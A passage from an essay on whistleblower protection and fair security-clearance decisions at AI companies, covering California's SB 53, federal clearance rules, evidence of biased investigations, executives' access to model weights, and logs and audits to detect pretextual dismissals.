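Before these dismissals in 2026, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for better whistleblower protection in an open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some staff a legal claim if they are barred for raising a safety concern. It forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

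Once an employee shows that her report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation, the company must meet a higher standard and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company would struggle to meet that standard with a true but trivial conduct charge if it had ignored the same conduct in others.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects a report only if it goes to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior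 executive, which might qualify if he reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial. Neither his chats with Greenblatt nor posts on X would qualify. The state's law on political activity may better cover Wang's signing of a letter.

Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, forbids government officials to use a clearance decision to punish a protected disclosure. Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. An employee can complain to the agency's inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the 2014 law required agencies to give the "utmost deference" to their own assessment of the threat. The law also created no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision, so the limits that *Egan* set on appeals remain. These protections don't cover a private company's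 own decisions about access, and it is unclear whether they would cover an agency that merely advised an AI company to exclude someone.

*The Daily Beast* reported in 2018 on an internal review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Many of the complaints may have been weak, but it is hard to believe that only one had merit.

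A federal bill would fill some of the gaps in whistleblower protection at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and let them complain to the Labor Department and then sue if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill went to a Senate committee and had not become law by the end of 2025.

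### When the retaliation claim is the shield

Strong protection against retaliation can also shield an employee who is a security risk. An employee who knows that investigators have found undisclosed payments to her from a foreign company could send the board a memo about safety that evening. Any action against her would then look like revenge. A company worried about that might leave her access in place for months, even though an insider could carry out a theft in one night.

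The Supreme Court said in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with a step it was considering before it learned of a complaint. A dated record of when a conduct inquiry began, who asked for it and what investigators were looking for therefore protects an honest company, and also shows if the inquiry began only after the complaint.

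An employee's complaint should also not stop a company from suspending that employee's dangerous permission, provided that nobody mentioned in the complaint makes the decision. The company must still investigate the complaint, because it can be accurate even if the employee has bad intentions. Someone preparing to exploit a gap in the controls is unusually likely to know about it.

### Unequal outcomes

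The hidden motive may be prejudice, as it was in the decades-long exclusion of gay staff, and those responsible may not recognise it in themselves. Detecting it would require comparing outcomes for people with similar records and jobs. Published figures on US clearances mostly count cases by agency or type of concern and include little information on race or national origin, so the best evidence comes from related fields.

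GAO, Congress's auditor, studied military justice in 2019, controlling for factors such as rank and education. Black and Hispanic service members were more likely than white ones to be the subject of a recorded investigation and to face the more serious kinds of court-martial. In most of the services, race made no significant difference to whether those courts convicted them. The disparity seems to arise early, when someone decides whom to investigate, so a company that audited only its final decisions would miss a similar pattern. The disparity doesn't prove bias, because GAO could not measure every difference in behaviour.

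Neutral criteria can also have unequal effects. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2014 that police had arrested 49 per cent of Black American men by age 23, compared with 38 per cent of white men. A rule that counted any arrest would therefore flag Black applicants more often, even though an arrest alone appears to be very weak evidence that someone would commit sabotage.

Some evidence on national origin comes from the legal scholar Andrew Kim, who examined 187 people charged under the US Economic Espionage Act up to 2015. About a fifth of the defendants with Asian names were never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the share among those with Western names. The sample is small, names are a crude guide to ancestry, and the study covers prosecutions rather than decisions by security officers. But the finding is consistent with investigators acting on weaker evidence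 when the suspect is Asian.

In the 1990s, officials suspected David Tenenbaum, a Jewish civilian engineer who worked on Army vehicles in Michigan, of spying for Israel. They used an application to upgrade his security clearance as a way to investigate him. The FBI searched his home in 1997, but prosecutors never charged him. In 2008, the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that he had faced unusual scrutiny because of his faith and background.

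### Founders and executives

Executives can usually reveal more than other staff, and fewer people are willing to question them. In December 1996, days after John Deutch stepped down as director of the CIA, security staff found classified files on unsecured computers at his home. The agency did not suspend his clearances until August 1999. Its inspector general later criticised how senior officials had handled the matter.

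*The New York Times* reported in December 2024, according to Reuters, that the Defense Department's inspector general, the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office had each opened a review of whether Elon Musk and SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, had met their duty to report matters such as his meetings with foreign leaders. The Air Force had also refused him a higher level of access. The newspaper did not report that he had disclosed any secrets, and Musk dismissed the story as an attack by enemies in government and the press.

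None of the three offices had published a conclusion by the end of 2025. President Trump, whose campaign Musk did much to fund, dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025 along with many others, though nobody has shown that the SpaceX review was the reason. The reports don't establish that Musk broke the rules. But without a published conclusion, SpaceX employees with clearances, who have similar reporting duties, cannot tell whether anyone enforces those duties against their chief executive.

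*The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking a higher clearance for Musk, because he would have to answer questions about drug use and foreign contacts. Not applying is reasonable if the executive goes without the access, but it becomes a privilege if he still gets the secrets through subordinates who answered those questions.

An AI company can apply that principle literally. Everyone, including the founders, who can export weights or run a model with its safeguards off should fill in the same form. An executive who doesn't want to can give up that access, since a chief executive rarely needs to move model weights personally. When someone senior keeps the access, a board committee should receive the security findings directly, because the security chief may report to that person, as Nvidia's will.

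### Safeguards against pretext

Anyone the employee has criticised should stay out of the whole case, not only the final vote, because whoever requests the inquiry and selects the evidence can shape the result. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. If the employee has criticised the chief executive or the head of security, an outside investigator should handle the case and report to independent board members.

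The company should also keep a log of conduct cases. Each entry would record the conduct, how the company learned of it, the person's permissions, the measure chosen and how long the decision took. Before excluding anyone, a panel would look up the most similar earlier cases and explain any difference in treatment. The employee could see a version without names. In a company with only a few dozen custodians, she might still guess who the others were, so an independent reviewer may have to make the comparison for her.

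The log needs to include cases that ended with no action. If five people used disappearing messages with outsiders and two lost their access, the records of the three who kept it are the company's most useful evidence for judging whether the conduct charge hid another motive.

An outside auditor can look for patterns that a panel reviewing one case would miss. Suppose 30 of 300 people with sensitive access have formally raised safety concerns, and the company excludes six people in two years, three of them from that group. If the company had chosen the six at random, the chance of picking three or more from that group would be about 1.5 per cent. That is a good reason to read the six files, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because people who test dangerous models have more reason to raise concerns and, since they handle more secrets, more chances to break the rules on them. The auditor should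 therefore compare staff who raised concerns with colleagues in the same jobs who didn't, and check who started each inquiry and when.

The auditor should be able to see the evidence the company will not publish. In the 2026 dispute, a reviewer acceptable to both sides could have read OpenAI's findings, questioned the three researchers and reported whether the evidence supported dismissal, without revealing anything about how Astra works.
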